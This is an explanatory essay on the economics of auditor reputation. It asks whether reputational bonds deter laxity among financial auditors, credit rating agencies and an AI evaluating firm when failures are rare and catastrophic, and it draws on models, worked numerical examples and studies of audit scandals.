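# Can reputation keep auditors and AI evaluators careful when failures are rare and catastrophic?

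## How is reputation supposed to keep an auditor honest?

An auditor is an outside party that checks a client's claims about itself and reports to other people who rely on the findings. The familiar example is the accounting firm that examines a company's financial statements for shareholders and lenders. Credit rating agencies, inspectors who certify dams and medical devices, and organisations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities do similar work. An auditor of company accounts has a conflict of interest, because the company it checks also hires and pays it. This is called the client-pays model, and the standard defence of it rests on reputation. On this argument, clients want an auditor's report only as long as outsiders believe it, so an auditor that lets its standards slip risks losing the reputation its business depends on.

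### Why companies pay someone to check them

Businesses commissioned audits long before the law required them to. *Japanese Stock Market Reaction to the Announcements of News Affecting Auditors' Reputation* (Frendy and Hu) cites research that traces voluntary audits back to the British merchant guilds of the early thirteenth century. Because investors don't know everything managers know, they may be unable to tell honest managers from dishonest ones, and so be suspicious of both. An honest manager then gains by paying for a costly check from someone investors trust. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) describes this as buying credibility.

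An auditor's credibility is valuable because it lets sound companies borrow on better terms. Suppose a company wants to borrow $100, and that a sound company has a 95% chance of repaying while an unsound one has a 60% chance. A lender who knows the company is sound breaks even by asking for about $105 back. A lender who knows only that half of all such companies are sound must ask for about $129. The sound company will therefore pay for a report that lowers its repayment from $129 to $105, provided that lenders believe the report.

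*The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003) models auditing with this kind of loan, except that lenders refuse to lend at all to a company they know is unsound. The audit reveals the company's condition only to the company and the auditor. An unsound company then needs a false report to stay in business, and it can negotiate with the auditor to get one. McLennan and Park note that the bribe can be disguised as part of a continuing relationship, for instance as a purchase of consulting services.

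Accountants have long known about this conflict. The Cohen Commission, which reported on auditors' responsibilities in 1978, thought that an auditor hired and paid by its client could not, in practice, be completely independent (Reynolds and Francis, 2000, *Does Size Matter?*). Auditors can also lose fees by reporting bad news honestly. An auditor that doubts whether a client can survive another year must say so in a "going concern" report, and research cited in the same paper found that clients switch auditors more often after receiving one.

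The conflict would matter less if readers could tell a good audit from a bad one. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. A clean report reads the same whether the auditor searched hard and found nothing, hardly searched, or found something and kept quiet. Shareholders do not see the details of the examination, but Simunic and Stein point out that they do see the name of the firm that signed. For years, many accountants held that even the name was irrelevant, because every audit had to meet the same professional standards.

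### A price worth keeping

The economics of the reputation argument comes from a paper about ordinary products. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked how a seller could credibly promise quality if buyers cannot check it before they pay and no court will enforce the promise. They assumed that managers care only about wealth, not honesty. They also assumed that if a seller cheats one customer, every customer finds out and leaves in the next period, and the seller cannot start again in the same trade under a new name.

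Even perfect word of mouth is not enough to keep sellers honest if competition has driven the price down to the cost of making the good properly. At that price, an honest seller makes no profit. A seller who delivers the cheap version at the full price makes a one-time profit and then loses all future sales, but those sales would have brought no profit anyway. Buyers can work this out, so they refuse to pay for anything above the minimum quality, and the good version never reaches the market.

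A higher price repairs this. Once the price stands above cost, the honest seller earns a surplus in every period, and a cheat gives that surplus up. Write H for the honest seller's profit per period, C for the cheat's profit in its single period, and r for the interest rate over the time between purchases. The honest stream is worth H/r today and the cheat's one haul is worth C/(1 + r), so honesty pays as long as

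C/H < (1 + r)/r.

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating for one period is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 21 times an honest period's profit. A higher price also raises the profit from cheating, since the cheat collects the premium too. Klein and Leffler show that under ordinary cost conditions, some finite price is still high enough to deter cheating.

Profits like these attract rivals, but a newcomer cannot win customers by charging less, because buyers take a low price as a sign that the seller has too little to lose. Rivals compete instead by spending money on things that would be worthless to a firm without customers, such as a logo or an expensive sign, until the sunk cost equals the present value of the premium and the profits disappear. Klein and Leffler liken this investment to collateral. An auditor's equivalent is its reputational capital,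 the present value of the future profit it earns because others believe it is careful. It serves as a quality bond, a deposit the auditor forfeits when someone exposes its laxity.

The mechanism works only if buyers don't know which period will be a seller's last. If they do know, they expect the seller to cheat in that period, since it has no later sales to lose, and they pay only for minimum quality. The seller then has no reason to behave well in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so nobody ever supplies high quality. Klein and Leffler add that buyers can still sensibly pay the premium if they know that every firm will close some day but not when. They also expect reputation to work best where interest rates are low and customers come back often, and they accept that government standards may be cheaper where contracts are costly to enforce and the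 gain from cheating is large.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how high the price has to go. If proper work costs c and the worst work that can still be sold costs c₀, a seller who milks its reputation for one period and leaves earns p − c₀. A seller who stays honest for ever earns (p − c) in each period, worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r in all. Setting the two equal gives

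p = c + r(c − c₀).

Suppose a careful audit costs $100,000, a sloppy one costs $60,000, and the interest rate is 10% a year. The price of a careful audit must then be $104,000. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) stresses that the extra $4,000 also repays the auditor for building its reputation. An unknown auditor has to do $100,000 worth of work for a $60,000 fee until clients learn to trust it. The $4,000 a year it earns afterward is a 10% return on the $40,000 it gave up.

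The same model covers cases where buyers learn about quality slowly or unreliably. If they take n periods to observe it, the price must include the gap between the costs of careful and sloppy work, multiplied by (1 + r)ⁿ. With a ten-year lag, the $104,000 audit has to sell for about $164,000. If buyers have only a 50% chance of noticing the quality in any period, the premium doubles from $4,000 to $8,000. Shapiro mentions safety features as an example of a quality that buyers may fail to detect even after purchase.

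It is hard to tell whether audit fees contain such a premium. Simunic and Stein reviewed the early evidence and found it mixed. The eight largest firms charged no more than others in a sample of 397 American audits, but significantly more in a sample of 136 Australian companies. Chen, Elemes and colleagues (2022) found that Britain's four largest audit firms earn higher profit margins than the rest. This fits the theory, but it could also be because the four firms face little competition.

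McLennan and Park think reputation may keep auditors honest only when competition is weak. In their model, auditors with a good reputation earn a premium only while such auditors are scarce. As their share of the market grows, the premium eventually shrinks, which weakens their reason to turn down bribes. Beyond a certain share, an arrangement in which trusted auditors stay honest cannot last.

### Many clients, one name

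DeAngelo applied the argument to auditing and used it to predict that larger audit firms will be more independent. As Simunic and Stein retell it, a client's first audit costs more than later ones because the auditor has to get to know the client. Firms competing for a new client offer a first fee below that cost, a practice called low-balling, and expect to recover the loss from later fees. Those later fees exceed the avoidable cost of serving the client. The excess is a quasi-rent, which the auditor loses if the client leaves.

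This quasi-rent weakens the auditor, because the client can threaten to leave and take it away. But an auditor with many clients has many quasi-rents, and getting caught bending the rules for one client puts the others at risk. Suppose each client brings in $200,000 a year above avoidable cost. If a firm with five clients bends the rules to keep one of them, it protects $200,000 a year but risks the $800,000 it earns from the other four. A firm with 500 clients would be risking nearly $100 million a year to protect the same $200,000.

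Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve, and they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a breach very vague. The second objection has force, because a large bond does not by itself make a firm good at finding breaches, though it does give the firm a reason to spend money looking for them and to report what it finds.

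The global firm owns most of the reputation, but the temptation to go easy on a client falls on the local office, which signs the contract, issues the report and may have only one listed client. Reynolds and Francis studied the large American audit firms of the 1990s and found that each firm's biggest client accounted for less than 0.2% of the sales of all the companies the firm audited. In a local office, the average client accounted for about 8%. Losing a large client could mean staff cuts and lower pay for the partners there.

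Even so, Reynolds and Francis found that among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, those that were larger relative to their auditor's office were more likely to receive a going concern report. They concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and of damage to their firm's reputation outweighed their dependence on the fee. However, the test compares large clients with small ones and assumes that offices treat the small ones objectively, so it could not detect an office that was equally lenient with all its clients.

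### The condition for careful work

In McLennan and Park's model, an auditor's misreporting comes to light only if the client fails, and an investigation then always reveals the truth. Audits cost nothing to perform, so the whole fee is profit. The smallest bribe a reputable auditor will accept is therefore the chance that the client fails multiplied by the discounted value of all the auditor's future fees. If an unsound client fails half the time and the future fees are worth nine years' income, the bribe must be at least four and a half years' income.

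The same logic covers an auditor that merely saves effort, and it allows for investigations that miss. An auditor does careful work when

s ≤ d · Δp · q · V.

Here s is what the auditor gains by being lax, such as hours saved or a grateful client. Δp is how much laxity raises the chance of a failure. Only this increase can influence the choice, because careful auditors have failures too. q is the chance that outsiders learn of the failure and trace it to the auditor. V is the reputational capital the auditor then loses, and d discounts that loss for the delay before it arrives.

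Suppose failures are fairly common, and laxity saves an auditor $1 million but raises the chance of a failure by five percentage points. The auditor's reputation is worth $100 million. Outsiders trace four in five failures to the auditor, and they do so immediately, so d = 1. The expected loss from laxity is 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 million, or $4 million. That is four times what the auditor would save, so it does the careful work without any regulator.

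If the failure instead takes ten years to surface and the auditor discounts the future at 10% a year, d is about 0.39 and the $4 million shrinks to about $1.5 million. Care still pays, but by a much smaller margin, and if the delay grows beyond about fourteen and a half years, the auditor does better by being lax. With the ten-year delay, outsiders must trace more than half of failures to keep the auditor careful, compared with only one in five if there were no delay.

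The inequality describes one decision about one client, but DeAngelo's large firm makes hundreds of these decisions with the same reputation at stake in each. Suppose the firm in the example is lax with 100 clients at once. It saves $100 million. If lapses come to light independently, there is about a 98% chance that at least one will. But the firm can lose its $100 million only once, so its expected loss is about $98 million. Being lax with a single client would lose money on average, but being lax with all 100 roughly breaks even. A firm with more reputational capital per client would not have this problem, which is a reason to measure V relative to the amount of work it secures.

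Each factor in the formula also stands for an assumption about the world:

- **Failures occur.** A lax audit of a company that prospers teaches its readers nothing. Frendy and Hu cite an estimate that audit failures affected less than 1% of annual filings in the United States between 1980 and 2004, and other kinds of failure are far rarer.
- **They surface while the auditor still cares.** The firm may outlive the delay, but the partner who signed may have retired.
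- **Outsiders trace them to the auditor.** A company can collapse after a perfectly good audit, and a deceitful client can fool a careful auditor. If outsiders cannot separate bad luck from laxity, they either excuse both or punish both.
- **Someone whose custom matters does the punishing.** Shareholders and lenders bear the loss, yet it is the client who hires. The threat works only if clients themselves come to want a different name on their accounts.

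Klein and Leffler could take the last point for granted, because the buyers their sellers cheat also decide whether to buy again. In auditing, it is open to doubt. Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?* cites two cases. The insurer AIG kept rehiring PwC after AIG's shareholders had sued the audit firm more than once and won settlements, and KPMG remained eligible for federal contracts after a record fine over tax shelters in 2005.

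### Those who thought reputation enough, and a rival account

The accounting profession believed the theory described it. Its American association argued in a 1997 white paper, which Reynolds and Francis cite, that existing incentives were enough to keep auditors independent. Philip Laskawy, who had recently retired as global chairman of Ernst & Young, said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?* that partners would generally never approve something improper for a large fee, because their firm's reputation mattered too much.

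Even after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in an accounting scandal that later destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, the finance professor Jonathan Karpoff argued that the value of a law-abiding reputation would do more than regulation to prevent the next scandal. He made the argument in a statement that the University of Washington published while Congress was debating tighter rules. He expected companies to pay more for audits that investors believed, and some audit firms to build stronger reputations to meet the demand. He also thought large increases in criminal penalties could do harm by displacing reputation as a check on fraud.

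His evidence came from a study with John Lott of 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud between 1978 and 1987. The companies' shares lost an average of $60.8 million in value. Fines, restitution and other legal costs explained only 5.5% of that, a little over $3 million, and Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs. This is good evidence that a damaged reputation can cost a company much more than the courts do, but weaker evidence that reputation deters auditors. The companies in the study were accused of committing fraud themselves, whereas an auditor's offence is usually missing someone else's. The study also covered only cases that had reached the press, so it left out frauds that nobody noticed. It therefore measures something like the formula's V after exposure, but a would-be cheat has to multiply V by the chance of exposure.

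According to the insurance explanation, investors value a large auditor because it has money they can sue for if the client collapses and its managers have none left. If this is right, reputation matters less. Frendy and Hu describe a study by Menon and Williams of an audit firm that dissolved because of litigation. Its clients' share prices fell at the news and did not recover when the clients appointed new auditors. This suggests that investors had lost a form of insurance, since the new auditors could vouch for the next year's accounts but could not be sued over the previous year's.

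Most evidence cannot separate the two explanations, because a scandal that ruins an auditor's name usually threatens its solvency too. When California's regulator considered revoking Ernst & Young's licence after the Lincoln Savings and Loan fraud, both explanations predicted that the share prices of the firm's clients would fall. Pacini and Hillison, in *Client-firm market reaction to regulatory action against a major accounting firm*, found only limited evidence that they did. The test is cleaner in countries where investors rarely win money from auditors. In Germany, where the law caps an auditor's liability, the shares of KPMG's clients fell after a scandal at one of them, which suggests that reputation mattered. Frendy and Hu ran a similar test in Japan after the camera maker Olympus admitted to hiding losses. They found no share-price reaction among 810 listed firms to the news about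 Olympus's auditors, although an earlier Japanese scandal had moved prices.

*Weak Incentives for Audit Quality*, a study of the auditing of American broker-dealers, attributes good audit work to both reputation and litigation risk. With liability included, the auditor compares s with d · Δp · q · (V + L), where L is the damages it would have to pay. If L were $50 million in the example with frequent failures, the expected loss would rise from $4 million to $6 million. But L cannot exceed what the auditor owns or has insured. Reynolds and Francis calculated that a claim for a fall of only 10% in the market value of a company the size of General Motors would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any of the five largest audit firms.

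## How large must the reputational stake be, and how large is it?

American courts have accepted the argument that a large auditor would never risk its reputation to please one client. Coffee (2019), in *Why Do Auditors Fail?*, quotes Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, who wrote in 1990 that it would be irrational for accountants to join a client's fraud because a reputation for honesty is their greatest asset. This comparison of the full value of a firm's reputation with a single fee leaves out the chance of exposure, which can be tiny when failures are rare.

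### What a rare failure does to the numbers

Take the auditor from the earlier example, which has a reputation worth $100 million and saves $1 million by being lax. When laxity raised the chance of a failure by five percentage points, the expected loss was $4 million and the auditor did careful work. Now suppose laxity raises the chance by only 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. Outsiders still trace four failures in five to the auditor, and they still do so immediately. The expected loss is

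0.0005 × 0.8 × $100 million = $40,000.

The auditor is lax because being lax saves it $1 million at an expected cost of $40,000. Care would pay only if its reputation were worth at least $2.5 billion.

In principle, higher fees could build a bond that large. In Shapiro's model, an audit that costs $100,000 to do carefully and $60,000 to do badly needs a premium of $4,000 over the cost of careful work if buyers always notice bad work after one period. If they notice it only once in 2,500 times, as in the rare-failure example, the premium must be 2,500 times larger, or $10 million. A client would pay $10.1 million for that audit only if the report saved it more than that.

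Buyers also need a way to tell whether the bond is big enough. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, point out that Klein and Leffler's buyers have to know what good work costs, since a high price deters cheating only if it leaves a high profit. When buyers don't know the cost, an efficient firm can reassure them by visibly sinking money into its business. It must sink more than an inferior firm could earn back by selling bad work at the high price before buyers noticed. In their model buyers notice after one period, but in the rare-failure example a lax auditor would complete an average of 2,500 engagements first.

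A large client list does more to deter laxity when failures are rare. When failures were common, an auditor that was lax with 100 clients at once roughly broke even, because it could lose its $100 million only once. With rare failures, a bond of $2.5 billion deters laxity with one client, and about $2.55 billion deters it with all 100, because the auditor is very unlikely to be exposed twice. That comes to about $25 million per client, which is more plausible for a large firm than for a small one. But this assumes the failures are independent. If the auditor uses one flawed method on every client, and all 100 audits fail together or not at all, it saves $100 million at the same one-in-2,500 risk of exposure, and deterring it would take a bond of $250 billion.

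### A larger harm does not make a larger bond

The calculation so far includes only the auditor's own losses. Suppose the rare failure would cost other people $100 billion. Careful work lowers the chance of failure by 0.05 percentage points, so it prevents an average of $50 million in harm per engagement. Society should be willing to spend up to that much on care, but reputation gives the auditor a reason to spend only $40,000.

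If the harm were $1 trillion, the efficient limit would rise to $500 million, but the auditor's limit would still be $40,000. A bigger disaster would probably attract more investigators, so outsiders might trace every failure to the auditor instead of four in five. That would raise the auditor's limit to $50,000. The limit could not go higher, because the auditor would already lose its whole reputation after every failure.

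The gap between $50 million and $40,000 comes from the size of the harm relative to the bond, since rarity lowers both figures in the same proportion. If the harm had been $100 million, about as much as the auditor's reputation is worth, reputation would have supported 80% of the efficient level of care, however rare the failure. Rarity matters because it shrinks the expected loss but not the cost of careful work. Catastrophes tend to cause harm far larger than the bond, and to be so unlikely that the risk of losing the bond doesn't justify even modest spending on care.

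The fees that build the bond don't grow with the harm either. In *The New, Post-Reputation Wall Street*, a chapter of his book *The Death of Corporate Reputation* (2013), Yale law professor Jonathan Macey likens hiring a reputable auditor to renting its reputation. The client will pay at most what it saves by borrowing more cheaply, which was $24 for every $100 borrowed in the earlier loan example. A loss that falls on strangers doesn't raise that limit unless the client expects to pay for it.

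Manufacturers have another kind of bond, which does grow with the number of failures. When the carmaker Kia had little reputation in Europe, it offered a seven-year warranty on every new car, so each breakdown cost it money. Macey explains that this works because cars break down one at a time and the maker can predict how many will. When a company goes bankrupt, all the bonds it has issued to investors lose value together, and no seller could afford to cover the losses. An auditor that tried to guarantee its clients against a single enormous loss would face the same problem.

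### The partner's stake and the firm's

The partner in charge of an audit decides how thoroughly to investigate, but bears only part of the damage to the firm's reputation if the audit fails. Honigsberg (2019), in *The Case for Individual Audit Partner Accountability*, argues that partners keep a disproportionate share of the revenue from their clients but split the losses from a failure with colleagues who cannot monitor them closely.

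Suppose 50 partners own the $100 million reputation equally, so that each has $2 million at stake. Even when failures are frequent and laxity has a 4% chance of exposure, each partner's expected loss is only $80,000. If the firm rewards a partner with a tenth of the $1 million saved by being lax, the partner gains $100,000 and prefers to be lax, although the firm's expected loss is $4 million. When failures are rare, the partner's expected loss falls to $800. It falls further if the partner will retire and take out their share of the firm before the failure surfaces.

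A client can also tempt the audit partner directly, rather than through the firm. When South Africa's VBS Mutual Bank failed in 2018, an investigation found that the KPMG partner who led its audit had borrowed heavily from the bank at below-market rates. Coffee reports that KPMG did not know about the loans. He also mentions a more ordinary temptation, which is that an auditor may hope for a job with the client. He notes that two-thirds of the finance chiefs at large British companies used to work for one of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

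Exposure hurts individual auditors but apparently doesn't ruin them. Krishnan and Park (2026) found that auditors whom American regulators had held culpable left their firms at three to four times the rate of their colleagues. Most who left a Big Four firm gave up public accounting, while most who left smaller firms stayed in the profession. The researchers found no sign of marked financial distress. Most large firms also limit their partners' liability, which gives partners' savings some protection. Lennox (2012) found that audit firms were more likely to adopt limited liability if they were large or exposed to lawsuits.

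Some people's reputations depend more on their own standing than on their employer's. Macey argues in *The Death of Corporate Reputation* that the personal reputations of "rain-makers", who bring in the business, have displaced those of their firms. A rain-maker who can take clients to a rival has little to lose if the firm is disgraced.

Honigsberg would have audit partners build reputations under their own names. Audit reports in the United States have had to name the lead partner since 2017. But *What's in a Name?* uses a model of the rule to show that it could lower audit quality, because partners have less reason to check their colleagues' work when those colleagues answer for their own mistakes. Deng, Kim and Ye identify another possible drawback in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*. A firm that fears losing its best partners to other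 employers may keep them away from the clients that would make them well known, even if those clients then get worse audits.

Firms can also change what they reward. A research summary from NTU (2026), a university in Singapore, describes audit firms under regulatory scrutiny that shifted partners' incentives from short-term financial targets toward audit quality. This would narrow the gap between the partner and the firm, but not the gap between the firm and society.

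### How much of the firm's value would exposure destroy?

The calculations above assume that exposure wipes out the auditor's entire reputation. If most clients stay, the stake is much smaller. In the example with frequent failures, the auditor profits from being careful only if exposure destroys at least a quarter of the $100 million.

Clients of the largest audit firms have few alternatives. Over 99% of companies in the S&P 500 index use one of the Big Four, according to Honigsberg. When 41 companies in Britain's FTSE 100 index changed auditor between 2013 and 2018, all chose a Big Four firm. Coffee notes that a global bank may find only one or two firms with the necessary expertise, and one of those may be earning too much as the bank's consultant to want the audit.

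He suggests that with so few rivals, a firm may only need to keep its reputation from falling far behind theirs. If all four firms have scandals, each gains some of the clients the others lose, and none has much reason to be better than the rest.

The law also supports demand for audits. Listed companies in Britain and the United States must have an audit whether or not investors trust it, so it is hard to prove that investors rely on the auditor at all. Credit ratings have had similar support. American regulators began using them to assess banks' bond holdings in 1930, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied capital rules for brokers to ratings from agencies it recognised. It recognised only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers then brought the total back to three.

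*Credit Rating Industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) describes two views of what credit rating agencies sell. The traditional view is that they lend issuers their reputation, as auditors do. The rival view is that they sell a "regulatory licence", a high rating that lets banks and insurers hold a bond at lower regulatory cost. Issuers will pay for such a rating even if nobody thinks it accurate. Jeon and Lovo see some truth in both views. In 2010 Congress ordered regulators to stop relying on ratings, but many private contracts and investment guidelines still require them.

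Auditors still have some reputation at stake. Coffee points out that some clients leave after a major scandal, and that companies pay the Big Four more than smaller auditors, which suggests that investors value the names. But exposure would cost a firm the difference between its profits with and without its good name, which may be much less than the firm is worth.

### Has the incentive weakened?

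Macey believes that the reputation theory once described Wall Street well and no longer does. One of his examples is the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which led Facebook's initial public offering in 2012. Investors who bought at the offer price of $38 lost more than a quarter of their money within a month. Lawsuits alleged that Facebook had shared gloomy forecasts with the banks selling its shares but not with the public. Macey writes that under the old theory a bank could not survive such damage to its reputation, yet Morgan Stanley kept its leading position and profited from trading the falling shares.

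The example is weaker than he makes it. He was writing within about a year of the sale, before any slow loss of business could have shown up. The claims in the lawsuits were still unproven, and investors may have blamed the price on the general excitement about Facebook. An underwriter also earns much of its money by selling shares, so its case is weak evidence about auditors.

Macey mainly blames regulation, because investors who think the government protects them have less reason to pay for a trusted name. In a 2013 interview with The American Interest, *The End of Reputation*, he added that SEC lawsuits used to shame a firm, but lost that effect once the agency had sued every major one. The firms usually settled without admitting or denying guilt, so outsiders could not tell which had done wrong. This lowers the chance that outsiders trace a failure to the right firm, which is part of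 the earlier condition for careful work.

The economist David Henderson (2014) found the book's conclusions broadly convincing, but thought that Macey sometimes overstated his case and that the book's evidence on the junk-bond financier Michael Milken undercut it.

A reply to Macey in ProMarket accepts that lawsuits reveal little when every firm is sued, but rejects his conclusion that less regulation would make reputation effective again. Regulation and misconduct could both have grown because the profits from cheating grew. Once those profits exceed anything a firm could lose in reputation, only the law can impose a large enough penalty. Investigations and trials also produce facts that help the public decide whom to trust, so cutting them back could weaken reputation further. The reply seems stronger than Macey's position where failures are rare, because the reputational stake is then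 too small to keep firms careful, even when the public knows exactly who was to blame.

Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, emphasized temptation after Enron's collapse. He told Multinational Monitor that an auditor would once have been irrational to risk its reputation for a client that provided less than 1% of its revenue. Once the same client also bought consulting, the auditor had much more to gain by pleasing it. Coffee also argues in *Understanding Enron* that auditors' expected liability for going along with misconduct fell during the 1990s.

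As evidence, he pointed to a rise in the number of companies that had to correct their published accounts, from an average of 49 a year between 1990 and 1997 to 156 in 2000, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The rise fits his explanation, although stricter checking could also produce more corrections.

Consulting is a weaker explanation for bad audits today. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling nine kinds of service to their audit clients, and the European Union later capped non-audit sales to audit clients at 70% of audit fees. Coffee cites a 2017 study that linked consulting revenue to worse audits before the American law but found no significant link afterward. The Big Four now sell most of their consulting to companies they do not audit, and by 2017 non-audit work brought in about 70% of their revenue. Coffee suspects that the consultants stay with the audit firms because they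 benefit from the famous names. If so, consulting has made those names more valuable as well as adding to the temptation to go easy on audit clients, though it isn't clear that a failed audit would drive consulting clients away.

By 2019, Coffee had come to the more basic explanation that many managers want an undemanding audit. Shares and options made up about 60% of chief executives' pay at S&P 500 companies by 2015, which gives managers a reason to prefer an auditor who will not challenge the earnings they report. If investors cannot tell good audits from bad ones, audit firms will compete on price and helpfulness, and an auditor with a reputation for toughness could lose clients.

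### The stakes beside the harms

The table compares what three parties could lose with how much depends on their work. In the rare-failure example, the chance of exposure is one in 2,500. The third column shows each party's expected loss if it has that chance of losing everything in the second column.

| Party | What it could lose | Expected cost at 1 in 2,500 | What depends on its work |
|---|---|---|---|
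| Average partner at a British Big Four firm | About £5.4 million (ten years' pay at the 2022 level, discounted at 10%) | About £2,100 | The accounts of large companies; one fraud that PwC missed at an American bank came to $2.3 billion |
| Moody's, a credit rating agency | About $18 billion (market value, end of 2005) | $7.2 million | Over $11 trillion of structured finance securities outstanding in the US (December 2008), rated by Moody's and its rivals |
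| Irregular, an AI evaluator | $450 million (valuation, September 2025) | $180,000 | $100 billion, if the harm is as large as in the example |

The partner's figure comes from *Reward for failure*, in which Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues found that average partner pay at Britain's Big Four was £872,500 in 2022. Ten years of that pay is a generous estimate of what a partner stands to lose, since a disgraced partner could usually find other work. Brackley and colleagues also found that fines for poor audits came to 0.85% of the firms' profits between 2015 and 2022. At that rate, fines would take about £7,400 from a partner's average annual pay.

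Moody's stake looks ample when compared with the fee for a single rating, which was about $80,000 to $100,000 for a $200 million corporate bond, according to Jeon and Lovo. With $18 billion to lose, the agency would be foolish to sell a false rating for $100,000 if the chance that it would ruin the agency exceeded one in 180,000. But that $18 billion market value included its regulatory licence, which did not depend on accuracy, and relaxing its standards could bring in fees from thousands of ratings at once. The harm could also exceed the stake, since a 1% loss on the $11 trillion of securities would come to $110 billion, about six times what Moody's was worth.

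Irregular tests AI models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mainly to find out how attackers could misuse them. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports that investors valued it at $450 million when it raised $80 million in September 2025, and that it employs about 35 people. Most of that value presumably reflects expected future business, which Irregular could lose if its reputation were ruined, so a larger share of its value may be at risk than at Moody's. But for reputation alone to justify $50 million of care per engagement, at a one-in-2,500 chance of exposure, an evaluator would need a reputation worth $125 billion, almost 280 times Irregular's valuation.

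## Can anyone tell a careful auditor from a lax one before a disaster?

A reputation, however large, keeps an auditor careful only if outsiders can learn whether the auditor deserves it. Financial auditors' mistakes surface fairly often, so outsiders have some evidence of how careful each auditor is. Where failures are rare, careful and lax auditors can both have clean records for many years.

### What a clean record proves

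Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If an auditor has handled n cases without a failure, an observer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor with 30 clean cases has shown only that it fails less than about one time in ten. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 cases, it would need about 30,000 clean ones.

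Someone choosing between auditors wants to know which kind each one is. For that, the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the auditor is careful than if it is lax. Suppose 1% of a lax certifier's cases fail and 0.1% of a careful one's do. A clean case then has a probability of 99.9% if the certifier is careful and 99% if it is lax, so it barely favours either. The ratios for separate cases multiply, and after n clean cases the total is

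(0.999/0.990)ⁿ.

An observer who starts by thinking the certifier is equally likely to be careful or lax needs a ratio of 19 to become 95% confident that it is careful. That takes about 325 clean cases, or about 33 years for a certifier that makes ten assessments a year. The table shows how quickly the wait grows as failures become rarer.

| Failure rate, lax | Failure rate, careful | Clean cases needed to go from 50% to 95% confidence | Years at ten cases a year | Chance that a lax certifier has a clean record after 100 cases |
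|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 31 | 3 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 325 | 33 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 3,270 | 327 | 90% |

In the earlier rare-failure example, a lax auditor had a one-in-2,500 chance of exposure on each engagement. Even if careful auditors never had a failure, an observer would need to see about 7,360 clean engagements to be 95% confident that an auditor was careful.

A failure is much stronger evidence than a clean case. If lax certifiers fail in 1% of cases and careful ones in 0.1%, one failure cancels out about 254 clean cases and lowers an observer's confidence that a certifier is careful from 95% to 66%. But this evidence can mislead, since over 325 cases about 28% of careful certifiers would have at least one failure and about 4% of lax ones would have none.

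These calculations also assume that every failure becomes public immediately. If failures take ten years to surface, the last ten years of cases can't yet be counted as clean, and the 33-year wait becomes 43. The calculations assume that cases are independent, too. If one flawed method could make them all fail together, as many ratings of mortgage securities did in the financial crisis, a few hundred clean cases might provide little more evidence than one. Finally, the calculations assume that future cases will resemble past ones.

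A regulator that pooled the records of many certifiers would learn mostly about their average. Suppose ten certifiers have each handled 100 cases without a failure. With 1,000 clean cases in total, their average failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But one of them could still have a failure rate of nearly 3%, because its own record covers only 100 cases.

### How a fund manager can copy a good record

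Investors have the same difficulty with hedge funds, which usually report their returns but not how they made them. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) calculates how long a manager with no skill can copy the results of a skilled one.

Suppose a skilled manager beats government bonds by 10% every year. An unskilled manager with $100 can match this by selling what amounts to insurance against a fall in the stock market. He sells 110 contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 if the market drops below a set level by a set date. At about 9 cents each, the contracts bring in $10, so he holds $110. If the market stays up, he puts the money in bonds for the rest of the year and reports that he beat them by 10%. If the market falls, he owes the buyers all $110 and the fund fails.

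If the contracts are fairly priced, the chance of ruin is at most about 9% a year. The manager therefore has at least a 38.6% chance of matching the skilled manager's record exactly for ten years. With a $100 million fund and the usual fees (2% of the fund each year and 20% of the gains), he can expect to earn more than $40 million over the decade, compared with more than $80 million for the skilled manager.

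Foster and Young point out that the unskilled manager may sincerely believe he can outsmart the market, and that whether he is sincere or a crook makes little difference to his investors. An auditor could deceive itself in the same way by trusting a cheap method that hasn't failed yet.

Foster and Young then tested four common proposals for changing how investors pay managers:

- **Pay bonuses only when the fund reaches a new high.** The unskilled manager's fund grows every year until it collapses, so he always qualifies.
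- **Hold back the bonus for ten years.** He has a 38.6% chance of collecting a very large bonus. Its expected value is $43.3 million, or about $26 million after discounting for the wait.
- **Make him invest his own money in the fund.** He can cancel out this risk with private trades. Even if he can't, the gamble is fair, so it doesn't lower the expected value of his stake.
- **Make him put down a deposit that he loses if the fund does badly.** This puts off the skilled manager just as much as the unskilled one.

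The deposit fails because a skilled manager could invest the money himself. Over ten years he would turn each $1 into about $2.59, measured against bonds, so he will accept the contract only if it pays him more than $1.59 for every dollar he deposits. The unskilled manager has a 38.6% chance of earning the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the dollar, so he also breaks even at a fee of $1.59. Any deposit large enough to deter him therefore deters the skilled manager too.

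These results assume that managers don't mind risk. A cautious manager might refuse the gamble, but Foster and Young note that he could spread it over several funds that appear to have separate management. *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, their 2010 version of the work, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on past returns alone, and that investors also need to see what managers hold and how they trade.

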